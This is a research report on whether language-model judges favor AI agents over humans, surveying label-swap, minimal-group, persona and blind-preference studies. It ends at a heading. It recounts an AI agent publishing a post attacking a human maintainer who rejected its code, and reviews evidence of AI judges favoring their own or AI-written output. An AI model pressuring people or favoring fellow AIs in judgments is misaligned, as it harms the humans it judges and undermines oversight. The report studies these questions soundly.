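# Do language models favor AI agents over humans when they judge disputes between them?

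## The question and the ideas needed to test it

This report asks whether language models favor AI agents over humans when judging disputes between the two. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do two jobs that people used to do. Some work as AI agents, which take actions on their own, such as submitting code or posting to a forum. Others work as judges and decide whether a code change is good enough, whether a post breaks the rules, or which side of a claim has the better case. A judge model is a language model that must decide between two parties or two pieces of work, and it will sometimes have to decide between a human and an AI agent.

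In software, AI tools already both write code and review it. Programmers propose changes to shared code as "pull requests", and a maintainer, the person who looks after the project, accepts or rejects them. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the open-source project SwiftTerm, estimates in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that about 80% of the pull requests it receives now involve AI in some way. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in repositories that take work from both humans and agents, AI tools were the only reviewers for 57.63% of the reviewed pull requests by agents and 52.93% of those by humans.

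### One dispute and three kinds of favor

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent submits a change that makes a date-reading function in an open-source library run a third faster. The maintainer, a human volunteer, rejects it. She writes that the change duplicates existing code in the library and that she suspects it mishandles dates before 1970. The agent appeals on the grounds that all the tests pass and nobody has produced a date that fails. The project sends appeals to a judge model, which reads the code, the rejection and the appeal, then decides whether to accept the change.

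In February 2026, a human and an AI agent had a dispute close to this kind, though no model judged it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, describes it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). He closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who can show that they understand the change. The agent then published a post that accused him of prejudice and demanded that projects judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. Shambaugh wondered whether ChatGPT, if an employer asked it to review his job application, would find the post and "sympathize with a fellow AI".

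If the judge model in the invented case wrongly rules for the agent, the error could have several causes.

The judge may have responded to the writing. The agent's appeal is fluent and answers each objection in order, while the maintainer wrote two blunt lines. If rewriting her lines in the agent's style would flip the verdict, that is a text effect, which can occur even when the judge has no information about who wrote what. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect by having models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions with no author named.

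The judge may instead have responded to the words "AI agent" in the case file. A label effect is a change in the verdict caused by naming the party as human or AI while the rest of the text stays the same. This effect may not favor the agent. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which source labels changed judges' verdicts. The judges gave experts the most credit, humans less and language models the least.

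If the agent and the judge run on the same model, the judge may instead be showing self-preference, which means favoring that model's output over comparable output from anyone else. *AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that models chose résumés they had written themselves over those written by humans or by other models. Self-preference would hurt an agent built on a rival company's model just as it hurts the maintainer, so "favoring AI" describes it poorly. Situations where it could occur are common, though. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 agent-written pull requests with at least one AI review, and in 208,145 of them the reviewer was the same product as the author. They had no matched set of human-written pull requests, so we cannot tell from their counts whether those reviewers were lenient.

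These effects can also offset each other. A judge that favors the agent for its prose but marks it down for being labeled an AI may look neutral in the totals.

### Bias as a difference between two verdicts

A usable definition of bias is the difference in the verdict when only the party's identity changes:

bias = P(party wins | labelled AI) − P(same party wins | labelled human)

P stands for probability, and the bar means "given that". Zero means the label makes no difference on balance, a positive number means the label "AI" helps the party that carries it, and a negative number means it hurts. To estimate the bias, a researcher runs each dispute twice, changing only the label. If the agent's side wins 60 of 100 disputes under the label "AI" and 52 of the same 100 under the label "human", the bias is +8 percentage points.

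The win rate alone would have been very weak evidence of bias. Agents might win 60% of appeals because they appeal only when they have a strong case, or because maintainers reject sound code in a hurry. If the same appeals had won 66% of the time under the label "human", the judge would be biased against agents by six percentage points, even though agents won most of their disputes. A judge could also rule against agents in 70% of cases and still be biased in their favor, if the cases were so weak that they would have lost even more often under the label "human".

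*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models treat requests to gain or remove power, defines bias in nearly the same way, as a difference in refusals between versions of a request that differ only in the identity, nationality or language involved. It measures bias as (b − c)/(b + c), where b counts the requests whose outcome moves toward refusal and c counts those that move away. Two judges with the same simple difference can have very different ratios. Over 100 disputes, a gap of eight points could come from eight verdicts that flip toward the agent and none that flip away, which gives a ratio of 1, or from 28 flips toward the agent and 20 away, which gives about 0.17. The second judge leans only weakly toward the agent, but nearly half of its verdicts changed between the two runs, because of the label or because the model does not answer the same way twice.

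The formula as written measures only label effects. If the agent's fluent prose persuades the judge, it does so under both labels, so the subtraction removes this text effect. To measure a text effect, a researcher has to keep the argument the same and change the wording. Measuring self-preference requires changing which model wrote the text or which model judges it.

Position bias can affect all of these measurements. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it as a model's tendency to favor an answer because of its position. If the agent's appeal always comes first in the file, a judge that favors whatever comes first will appear to favor agents. Researchers usually show each pair in both orders, which cancels this false preference but also makes a real one look smaller. Laurito and colleagues calculate the effect for a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time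 regardless of content, and picks the model-written item in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, it picks the model-written item 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, so a strong preference in the cases decided by content looks mild overall.

### What to hold the verdict against

Some disputes have a known right answer. If the new date function fails when run on a large set of dates before 1970, the maintainer was right and a judge that sided with the agent made a mistake. Over many such cases, one can count whether the judge's mistakes go against the human more often than against the agent. *Grounded but Not Immune* describes two judges that checked the same database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One had also received a false warning attributed to an expert. It wrongly marked the run as failed, with a score of 0.70 against the other's 0.99. Most disputes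 can't be checked this way. Whether a faster function is worth some duplicated code, for example, is a matter of judgment. Even when there is a right answer, a judge may err against humans more often only because faults in agents' code are harder to spot.

Where there is no known correct answer, a model's choices can be compared with those of human judges. Laurito and colleagues call a model biased only if it picks model-written text more often than people do. This comparison mattered for scientific abstracts, because their human assistants, who did not know who had written each version, also chose GPT-4's about 60% of the time. People and model disagreed far more in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compared literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an automated judge gave those drafts an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. Elo scores are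 calculated from wins and losses in paired contests, and on the usual scale a gap this large means the higher-rated side wins almost every time.

People can also judge humans more harshly than AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants to assign blame for harm in scenarios with one human and one AI, then swapped their roles. In one pair of scenarios, the AI received about 74 points of blame in one role, where a human received 94, and about 26 in the other, where a human received 50. The human therefore received at least 20 points more blame than the AI in each role. A judge model that disagrees with people like these might be biased toward AI, or it might be correcting for a bias against humans. Comparing the model's judgments with theirs can show that the two differ, but not which is wrong.

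The swapped case avoids both difficulties because each dispute serves as its own comparison. The code, the argument and the prose are identical in the two versions, so none of them can explain a changed verdict. This makes it the best yardstick for whether the label matters, but it cannot show which verdict was correct. It also depends on the judge believing the label, and a judge may not believe that an irritated volunteer wrote a tidy, bulleted appeal. Exchanging the labels also changes both parties at once, so the verdict may change because the label "human" helped the agent's side, because the label "AI" hurt the maintainer's side, or both. Martorell and colleagues met the same problem when they exchanged the countries of two parties, and they estimated each party's contribution separately.

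### Identity as evidence

Even if the swap shows a bias, it may be unclear whether the judge did anything unreasonable. Economists distinguish statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses group membership as a clue to something it cannot see directly, from taste-based discrimination, in which it favors or disfavors a group for its own sake and would do so even with full information.

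The label "AI" can be relevant evidence. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, 2026) found that agents often missed chances to reuse existing code and produced more redundancy than human developers did, which was the maintainer's complaint in the invented case. The label also bears on who will be responsible for the code later. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests, and they valued a clear statement of who owned the change.

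Knowing whether a human or an agent wrote a code change should matter less as the judge gets stronger evidence about the change itself. Suppose 80% of humans' changes are sound and 70% of agents' are. The judge then reads the code and finds evidence that is three times as likely if the change is sound as if it is faulty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the odds by three. The odds that the human's change is sound go from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92.3%, and the odds for the agent's go from 7:3 to 7:1, or 87.5%. The gap falls from ten points to about five. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely under a sound change, both figures would exceed 99.5% and the gap would be about 0.2 points.

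That suggests a way to tell the two kinds of discrimination apart. If a judge uses the label as evidence, the label's effect should fade as the case file becomes more conclusive. If the effect persists even when the tests settle the matter, the judge is giving weight to identity itself, or to a badly exaggerated idea of how often one group errs. Models may hold outdated beliefs because they learn from text that may be years old. De Icaza writes that over the last year AI fixes went from plainly wrong or lazy to roughly right. A judge whose training data came mostly from the earlier period could rate agents lower without any distaste for them.

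The definition of bias above includes all of this, because it counts any change in the verdict caused by the label, whatever the reason. A nonzero result therefore leaves open whether the change was fair.

### Where the designs come from

The label swap comes from field experiments on hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each one a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Because the names were random, the two sets of résumés were equally good on average, and only the names could explain a difference in callbacks. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were treating the names as a sign of social class, which would have been a form of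 statistical discrimination. Carlsson and Rooth later ran a similar experiment in Sweden with Swedish-sounding and Arabic-sounding names. Laurito and colleagues modeled their tests of language models on that study, but left out the explicit label and relied on writing style to indicate the author's identity. The original design, with an explicit label, works well for code review. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) gave human reviewers the same Python segments with or without a label saying that AI had generated them.

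The psychologist Henri Tajfel used minimal group experiments to test whether people discriminate between groups even without a history of conflict or hostility. Experimenters usually divide strangers into groups on some trivial ground, such as a preference for one painter over another, then have each person share out points or money between an anonymous member of their own group (the ingroup) and one of the other (the outgroup). The participants have no grievances and know nothing else about the recipients, so if they still favor their own group, the division itself must be responsible. Tajfel concluded in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970) that the division alone is apparently enough to cause discrimination.

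A judge model may likewise treat "AI" as the name of its own team. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave the allocation task to language-model agents and told some of them that the other group consisted of humans. A preference for "blue" over "gold" cannot be statistical discrimination, because those labels tell a model nothing about the group members. "Human" and "AI" carry a lot of information, so a preference between them could reflect beliefs about honesty, need or competence. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that the effect of a bare group label shrank sharply once agents could keep the points for themselves. A judge in a code dispute gives up nothing whichever side wins, so its situation is closer to the version where agents could not keep the points and the labels had a larger effect.

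### How thin the direct evidence is

No experiment published up to early December 2026 appears to have had a judge model decide disputes between humans and AI agents, then swapped the "human" and "AI" labels. The two closest studies, both from the autumn, have results that point in opposite directions.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, along with replies from seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. With no group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 17.4% when the seven were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labelled as human participants, which is too close to the unlabelled rate to count as a difference. The AI label therefore increased deference somewhat, but nobody in the experiment had something to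 win or lose, as a party to a dispute would.

Martorell and colleagues compared how models responded to requests from a human user and to versions in which the user said it was an AI agent. Across 24 models, the odds of a refusal roughly doubled for the agent when the request would shift power, and rose by 43% on control requests that would not. The models were therefore less willing to help a user that identified itself as an AI, but they were not judging a dispute between two parties.

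A judge in the code dispute does some of each. It decides how far to believe the agent's account of the tests, and its ruling gives the agent a say over what goes into the library against the maintainer's wishes. Both studies also got these figures from models that answered without reasoning first. When Soffer and colleagues had the models reason first, the extra deference to AI participants was no longer statistically detectable.

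## Minimal group experiments with AI agents and humans

Minimal group experiments can help show whether a judge model treats AIs as its own side. In the original studies, Tajfel randomly assigned teenage boys at a Bristol school to groups, but led them to believe he had sorted them by how they estimated the number of dots on a screen, or by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then split money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The boys stayed close to an even split when both recipients belonged to the same group, but most gave more to the member of their own group when the recipients came from different groups. In the painting version, they often accepted less money for their own group if that put it further ahead of the other.

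*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which repeats classic psychology experiments on language models, puts the typical human result at about 0.35. This is the gap between the two groups' points divided by the total, so people give their own group roughly 67 or 68 of every 100 points.

### Sixty-four agents and a table of payoffs

Wang and colleagues set up a similar task with 64 AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In one condition, they split the agents at random into two groups of 32. In the other, they put all 64 agents in a single group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans, although no humans took part.

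On each trial, an agent chose one of 13 columns in a table with two rows. The top number in a column went to one recipient and the bottom number to the other, and the choosing agent got nothing. Column 1 was best for the top recipient, column 13 was best for the bottom one, and column 7 treated them equally. When the recipients came from different groups, the agent's own groupmate was in the top row, so a low column number meant favoritism toward the groupmate.

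The table had three versions, which differed in how much the outsider lost when the groupmate gained. In the equal-penalty version, the outsider lost one point for each point the groupmate gained. Column 7 gave 12 points to each, column 4 gave 15 to the groupmate and 9 to the outsider, and column 1 gave them 18 and 6. In the double-penalty version, the outsider typically lost four points when the groupmate gained two, and column 1 gave the groupmate 12 and the outsider −21. In the half-penalty version, the outsider typically lost two points when the groupmate gained four, and column 1 gave the groupmate 19 and the outsider −14.

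The agents also made choices in which both recipients belonged to the agent's own group or both belonged to the other group. These choices show which column an agent picks when group membership gives it no reason to prefer either recipient. The table below gives the agents' mean column.

| Version | Agent groups: one recipient from each | Agent groups: both from own / both from other | Human outgroup: one recipient from each | Human outgroup: both from own / both from other |
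|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 4.67 | 6.78 / 6.72 | 6.73 | 6.70 / 6.86 |
| Equal-penalty | 4.17 | 6.84 / 6.88 | 6.72 | 6.91 / 6.91 |
| Half-penalty | 2.84 | 6.78 / 6.47 | 6.95 | 7.05 / 6.94 |

The shift toward the groupmate was statistically significant in all three versions when both groups were agents, but none of the differences was significant when the outgroup was human.

In the equal-penalty results, a mean column of 4.17 gives the groupmate about 14.8 points and the outsider 9.2. The gap is 5.7 points out of 24, or 0.24 of the total, which is below Bose's human figure of 0.35. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the gap in this table cannot exceed 0.5 of the total, even in column 1. With a human outgroup, the mean column of 6.72 gives the agent about 12.3 points and the human 11.7.

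The half-penalty version produced the largest shift but is the hardest to interpret. Column 7 gives each recipient −2, for a total of −4, while columns 1 and 13 each total +5. An agent that wanted to maximize the total would therefore choose one of the ends, and group membership might only decide which end. The double-penalty version avoids this problem because column 7 totals zero and column 1 totals −9. Agents still averaged 4.67 in that version, so they typically took more from the outsider than they gave to their groupmate.

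Wang and colleagues also checked that the agents were not just choosing low column numbers. When the researchers swapped the rows of the equal-penalty table, the agents' choices moved to the other end, as expected if they favored their own group. The agents' explanations were also consistent with favoritism. One agent, Student 32, chose column 7 of the half-penalty table when both recipients came from the same group, explaining that this was fair. When the recipients came from different groups, it chose column 1 and explained, "I want to support my own group member the most".

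### The hypothesis of a protective norm

Wang and colleagues explain these results with two mechanisms. They argue that models learn from human writing to favor "us" over "them", and that models also learn a separate norm about how to treat humans, which suppresses this bias when the other side is human. On this account, the norm works only while the agent believes it is dealing with humans. Corrupting that belief did bring the bias back, and a prototype safeguard for identity information largely removed it again.

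There is good evidence that language models write more favorably about "we" than about "they". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", aiming for 2,000 from each model. A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". Only four of the 56 models showed no increase in positive sentences after "We are", and only six showed no increase in negative sentences after "They are". The published version (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to 77 models.

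The same pattern occurs in human writing. In four large collections of web text of the kind used to train models, Hu and colleagues found that "we" sentences had 68% higher odds of being positive than "they" sentences, and "they" sentences had 69% higher odds of being negative. They then trained some of the models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. In those models, the training raised the figure for positive "we" sentences from 86% to 361% and the figure for negative "they" sentences from 82% to 550%. For one small model, GPT-2, they also tried removing the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the partisan posts before training. The resulting bias was about as low as in the original model, or lower. This is strong evidence that the bias comes at least partly from the training text.

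Humans wrote the training text, so a model's "we" doesn't necessarily mean AIs. In that text, "we" meant a family, a company, a party or a country. A model that learned only to favor whatever "we" meant there could just as well favor humans over machines. The models people talk to have also been trained further to follow instructions. In matched comparisons, Hu and colleagues found that this training reduced hostility toward "they" but not warmth toward "we".

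Soffer and colleagues' experiment on deference to a wrong majority provides the best independent evidence for the protective norm. Unlike in the allocation task, the prompt identified the models as AI assistants. The models went along with the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the other participants were unlabeled, 4.2% when the others belonged to an arbitrary different group, such as Group Green, and 6.9% when the others belonged to a different family of models. The models usually gave less weight to outsiders' answers, but humans had about as much influence as unlabeled participants.

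Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Training that rewards deference to people may override the usual discount, which would be a version of the protective norm. The second explanation, which requires no special norm for humans, is that models may already assume unlabeled study participants are human, so the label adds no information.

Even if the norm exists, it may not make a judge neutral. The same models deferred somewhat more to AI assistants than to unlabeled participants, so a model may favor AIs without penalizing humans. Only one party can win a dispute, so favoring the agent would hurt the human just as much as penalizing the human would.

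### Whose team?

The allocation experiment is weaker evidence about humans and AIs than it appears, mainly because the agents had little reason to think of themselves as AIs. The profile that Wang and colleagues print tells each agent that it is a student at a boarding middle school, with a name, age, gender, interests and personality traits. The task instructions also call it a student. An agent playing a 13-year-old may well treat a group of humans as its own kind. If so, the favoritism could have vanished without any special norm, because the description "human" blurred the line between the groups.

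The experiment also has no condition in which agents learn that the other group consists of AIs. In the all-agent condition, the groups were called only Group A and Group B. We therefore can't tell whether the word "human" removed the favoritism or whether any informative description, such as "All members of the other group are nurses", would have done the same. A better design would separately vary whether the agent knows that it is an AI and whether the prompt describes the other group as human, as AI or not at all.

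The all-agent condition does show favoritism toward an arbitrary team, but this need not help AI agents in disputes with humans. In the hypothetical code dispute, the judge model and the human maintainer both work for the library project, and the agent is an outsider. If judges see the project as their team and favor their team, they will lean toward the human. A dispute study could separate loyalty to a team from loyalty to AI agents by adding a condition with arbitrary team names.

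The allocating agents also belonged to one of the groups, whereas a judge is supposed to belong to neither. Their instructions gave them a possible motive for favoritism that a judge lacks. An agent got no points from its own choices, but according to the prompt, its final outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. An agent that expected groupmates to favor each other might therefore have favored them in return.

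Memory may also have enlarged the effect. The agents wrote reflections after each trial and could use them later. Over the trials, their choices moved further toward their own group in the all-agent condition but became more even when the outgroup was human. A judge that sees each dispute in a fresh session would have no such record to build on, though a judge that keeps notes on earlier cases might.

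### Older models, newer models and replication

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the human-outgroup condition, so the result still rests on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Other researchers have studied groups of agents, but without comparing human and AI recipients. For example, *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) describes 500-turn simulations with six model families in which the visibility of group labels varied. In Chen's summary of the results, trust within a group reinforced itself.

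Chen's own experiments come closest to a replication of the all-agent condition. Agents in two arbitrary groups divided ten points between a groupmate and an outsider. When the agents lost nothing by giving, GPT-4o mini gave the groupmate 2.72 more points because of the group label, an effect in the same direction as in the all-agent condition. Most of the later OpenAI models showed far more favoritism. The effect was 9.57 points out of a possible 10 for GPT-5.6 Terra, but 0.00 for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which split the points evenly.

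The large effects also depended on how Chen phrased the task. The prompt told the agent that it would receive nothing either way, and deleting that sentence cut the share of choices that gave all ten points to one recipient from more than half to 25%. Wang and colleagues' prompt contains a similar sentence. Letting agents keep points for themselves cut GPT-4o mini's favoritism to 1.53 points and GPT-5.6 Terra's to 2.25.

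A model that splits points evenly in one setting may still favor a group in another. Chen also gave agents an invented record of ten earlier rounds. After seeing a record in which each group favored its own members, GPT-6 Astra gave its groupmate 5.6 points more than the outsider. After seeing a second record, in which its own group had favored the other side, it gave the outsider 6.7 points more. All 15 OpenAI models favored the outsider after the second record. Claude Opus 5.5 did too, by 3.2 points, but it favored its groupmate by only 0.8 points after the first. These models seem to have copied the behavior they saw rather than acted on a fixed attachment to their side. A judge model that can read a project's past rulings might therefore pick up any bias in them, in either direction.

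Models may also recognize the experiment from their training data, since psychology textbooks often describe minimal group studies and what participants usually do in them. Bose tested for this by naming the classic experiment in only some of the prompts. The clearest result came from the Asch conformity experiment, in which a group gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B went along with the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never when it didn't.

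On the minimal group task with groups based on Klee and Kandinsky, the same model refused to divide the points 14.4% of the time when the prompt did not name the study and 23.8% when it did. When the prompt named the study and the model answered, its favoritism ranged from 0.08 to 0.25, depending on the personality in the prompt, compared with 0.35 for humans. Adding a one-sentence personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable, cut refusals to between 0% and 4.4%. The student profiles in the allocation experiment could similarly have made agents more willing to discriminate by group than a model without a role.

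Wang and colleagues' task prompt does not name Tajfel, but its two meaningless groups and its table with two rows and 13 columns strongly hint at his experiments. Recognizing them could explain both main results. A model that knows the textbook finding would favor its own group in the all-agent condition. When told that the other group is human, it might take this as a sign that the study is about how AIs treat people, and then behave well. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because Bose did not test whether such hints are enough for recognition when the prompt leaves out the name.

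### From sharing points to believing claims

A judge mostly has to decide whom to believe, which the allocation task does not test. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested this with groups of three agents, each given a persona, a one-sentence description of a person. One agent answered a multiple-choice question, then saw the answers of an agent with a similar persona and an agent with a different one, and answered again. In the paper's example, the first agent is a software engineer and the other two are a data scientist and an artist. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

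The most informative trials are those in which both of the others gave wrong answers, because neither deserved to be believed. The researchers measured how much more often the agent adopted the similar persona's wrong answer than the different persona's. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, the difference was 4.3 percentage points when the two personas were almost equally similar to the agent's own, and 20.8 points when one was nearly identical and the other unrelated. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from zero to 35.5 points. In a few combinations of model and test, the different persona had slightly more influence, but the widest contrast in personas always produced a clear preference for the similar one.

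This preference also made agents ignore correct answers. With the widest contrast, GPT-4o was right on 52.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions when both other agents were wrong. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when the agent with the similar persona gave the correct answer, but only to 58.0% when the agent with the unrelated persona did. Hiding the other agents' personas, but not their answers, brought the bias close to zero.

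The preference was smaller when the agent heard from only one other agent. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer on MMLU-Pro 38.3% of the time when it came from a similar persona and 30.8% when it came from a different one. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 75.5% and 72.6%. Disputes resemble the version with two agents that disagreed. Lei and colleagues also found that the bias was larger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate on its own (a correlation of −0.70), and that it persisted on questions with no definite right answer. Many disputes that reach a judge are hard or have no definite answer.

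This preference may not all be unfair bias. It is reasonable to trust a data scientist over an artist on a technical question, and a persona similar to an engineer's will often have technical knowledge. The personas covered many occupations, so similarity and expertise would not always have gone together, but the preference may still partly reflect a sensible use of evidence. The models were also playing characters, so a model playing an engineer may be portraying that character accurately when it trusts other engineers.

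More importantly for disputes with humans, everyone in the experiment was an AI agent. The prompt told the agent that it was an AI with a certain persona and described the others as agents too. A judge that sided with the more similar party would favor an AI over a human only if it treated being an AI as the similarity that mattered. A judge given the persona of an experienced open-source maintainer might side with the human volunteer instead.

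Information about individuals can outweigh the group label, at least in stronger models. In one of Chen's tests, an agent divided points between a groupmate who had repeatedly been stingy to it and an outsider who had repeatedly been generous, with the group labels hidden when it chose. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, by up to 8.9 points out of 10. The four smallest, including GPT-4o mini, still favored the groupmate. Showing the labels when the agent chose tipped two mid-sized models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, back toward the stingy groupmate, by 0.5 and 1.4 points.

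## Choices between human-written and model-written text without labels

In the group experiments, each model was told which side the others were on. In blind studies, the judge model receives only the texts, with no information about who wrote them, so any preference must come from the writing itself. These studies provide some of the strongest evidence that models favor AI-written work, although none of those below involved a dispute.

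### Early evidence from search systems

A dense retriever is a search system that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how well their numbers match the query's. Dai and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 rewrite human-written passages without changing their meaning, then compared how retrievers ranked the two versions. The retrievers tended to rank the rewritten passages higher. Dai and colleagues called this tendency source bias.

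Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result and looked for its cause. They put both versions of every passage into one collection and counted how often a relevant passage of each kind ranked first. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the retriever ANCE ranked a relevant human-written passage first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant rewritten one for 24.7%.

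The last stage of a retriever's training usually uses MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries paired with relevant passages. Before this stage, the retriever Contriever favored the human-written passages on SciFact by 27.7% to 22.7%, but afterwards it favored the rewritten ones by 31.0% to 24.0%. The other retrievers tested had mixed preferences before this stage, and all of them favored the rewritten passages afterwards. The bias therefore seems to come from training rather than anything inherent in how retrievers work.

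Researchers disagree about why retrievers favor model-written text. Wang and colleagues proposed that retrievers mistake predictability for relevance, since model-written text is usually easier for a language model to predict. But when Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own internal representations, it matched relevance little better than chance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) instead attributes the preference to training data in which superficial features of a text happen to predict relevance, so retrievers learn to use them as shortcuts. Under either explanation, a retriever can favor AI-written text without having any concept of an AI author.

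### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues had models choose between texts rather than rank them. The final version of their study, published in PNAS in July 2025, used 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human-written texts were the site's product descriptions, the papers' abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote a competing text for each item. The same five models then judged the texts, choosing between the human version and each model's version.

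Laurito and colleagues tried to keep the content of each pair the same. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a plain list of features, and the writing model worked from the title and that list. For papers, the writing model got the full text without the abstract, plus a note on length, because its abstracts would otherwise have been two to three times as long as the human ones. For films, it got only the title and year and had to rely on what it had learned about the film in training, so the two summaries could differ in which events they covered as well as in style.

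Laurito and colleagues asked the judges to choose between the products, papers or films described, not to pick the better text. In the product prompt, printed in the 2024 version of the paper, they told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it had to pick one option, even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". Both descriptions were of the same product. For papers, they asked which of two would be more appropriate for a literature review with room for only one, and for films, which one to recommend buying. A judge that considered only the product, paper or film would have had no reason to consistently favor human-written or model-written text.

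The researchers showed each judge every pair twice, once in each order, and each judge answered in free text. They then used a second query to extract the choice from each answer, and left out answers with no clear choice.

For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, chose between the human-written texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They didn't know who had written each text, and they could say they had no preference. The table shows how often the models and the assistants chose the model-written version.

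| Items | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | +53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | +37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | +12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

All five models shared the preference on products. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reconstructed the results from the published counts and found that the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. The lowest rate is more than twice the assistants' 36%. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the range was 55% to 76%. His figures imply that, averaged over all five writers and all five judges, models chose the model-written version about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

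People and models both judged GPT-4's texts more appealing than GPT-3.5's, though people barely distinguished the two for films. People and models differed on whether either GPT model's product descriptions were better than the human-written ones.

The film results deserve less weight than the others. GPT-3.5 often failed to make a clear choice between films. Żatuchin also found three runs of one comparison, all with the same prompts, in which the model-written summaries were chosen 54%, 66% and 70% of the time.

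### Why products made the clearer case

Laurito and colleagues use "discrimination" narrowly, to mean a consequential pattern of choices that depends on who the candidates are and not on anything relevant to the choice. In the 2024 version, which covered only products and papers, they considered the evidence of discrimination clear for products but inconclusive for papers.

One reason was that the human assistants usually preferred the human-written product descriptions, so whatever led the models to choose the model-written versions was not something people recognized as a sign of a good product. With papers, the assistants, like the models, leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts, which may simply have been better.

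The other reason is that an abstract is a sample of the paper's own writing, so a reader who finds it clear has some grounds to expect a clear paper, whereas a well-written listing tells a buyer very little about a stapler. A judge that favors good abstracts may be making a sensible inference, even though both abstracts in this experiment belonged to the same paper and the inference gave no reason to choose one over the other.

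The published version replaced the mixed conclusion with a single measure of AI–AI bias, the gap between models' choices and people's. This gap is 17 points for GPT-4's abstracts. The reasoning is that people's preference sets an upper limit on how much real information the prose carries, so any stronger preference among the models must be bias.

That limit is open to question because models may notice useful signals in an abstract that a research assistant misses. Laurito and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that models might be "superhuman" shoppers. For products, the argument hardly depends on the exact limit, because quality could explain the models' choices only if they had found a sign of it that pointed the opposite way from people's judgment. For papers, people and models leaned the same way to different degrees, so a modest advantage in reading abstracts could explain much of the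 gap.

### The human panel

Only six assistants judged each kind of item, so one person's taste could noticeably shift the human figures. If each made the same number of choices, replacing someone who picked the model-written text 60% of the time with someone who always picked it would raise the panel's rate by almost seven points. That would leave most of the 53-point gap for products, but it would remove more than a third of the gap for GPT-4's abstracts and more than half for its film summaries. Laurito and colleagues describe their human test as preliminary and its findings as "not definitive".

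The 2024 version counted the assistants' answers differently from the models'. The assistants made 279 choices about GPT-4's abstracts: 167 for GPT-4's version, 88 for the human one and 24 for neither. The reported rate of 60% includes the 24 in the total, which in effect counts them against GPT-4, while the models' unclear answers were left out of their total. Leaving out the 24 would give 65%. If the published version used the same method, its gap for abstracts is a few points too large.

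### Style, polish and the exchange in PNAS

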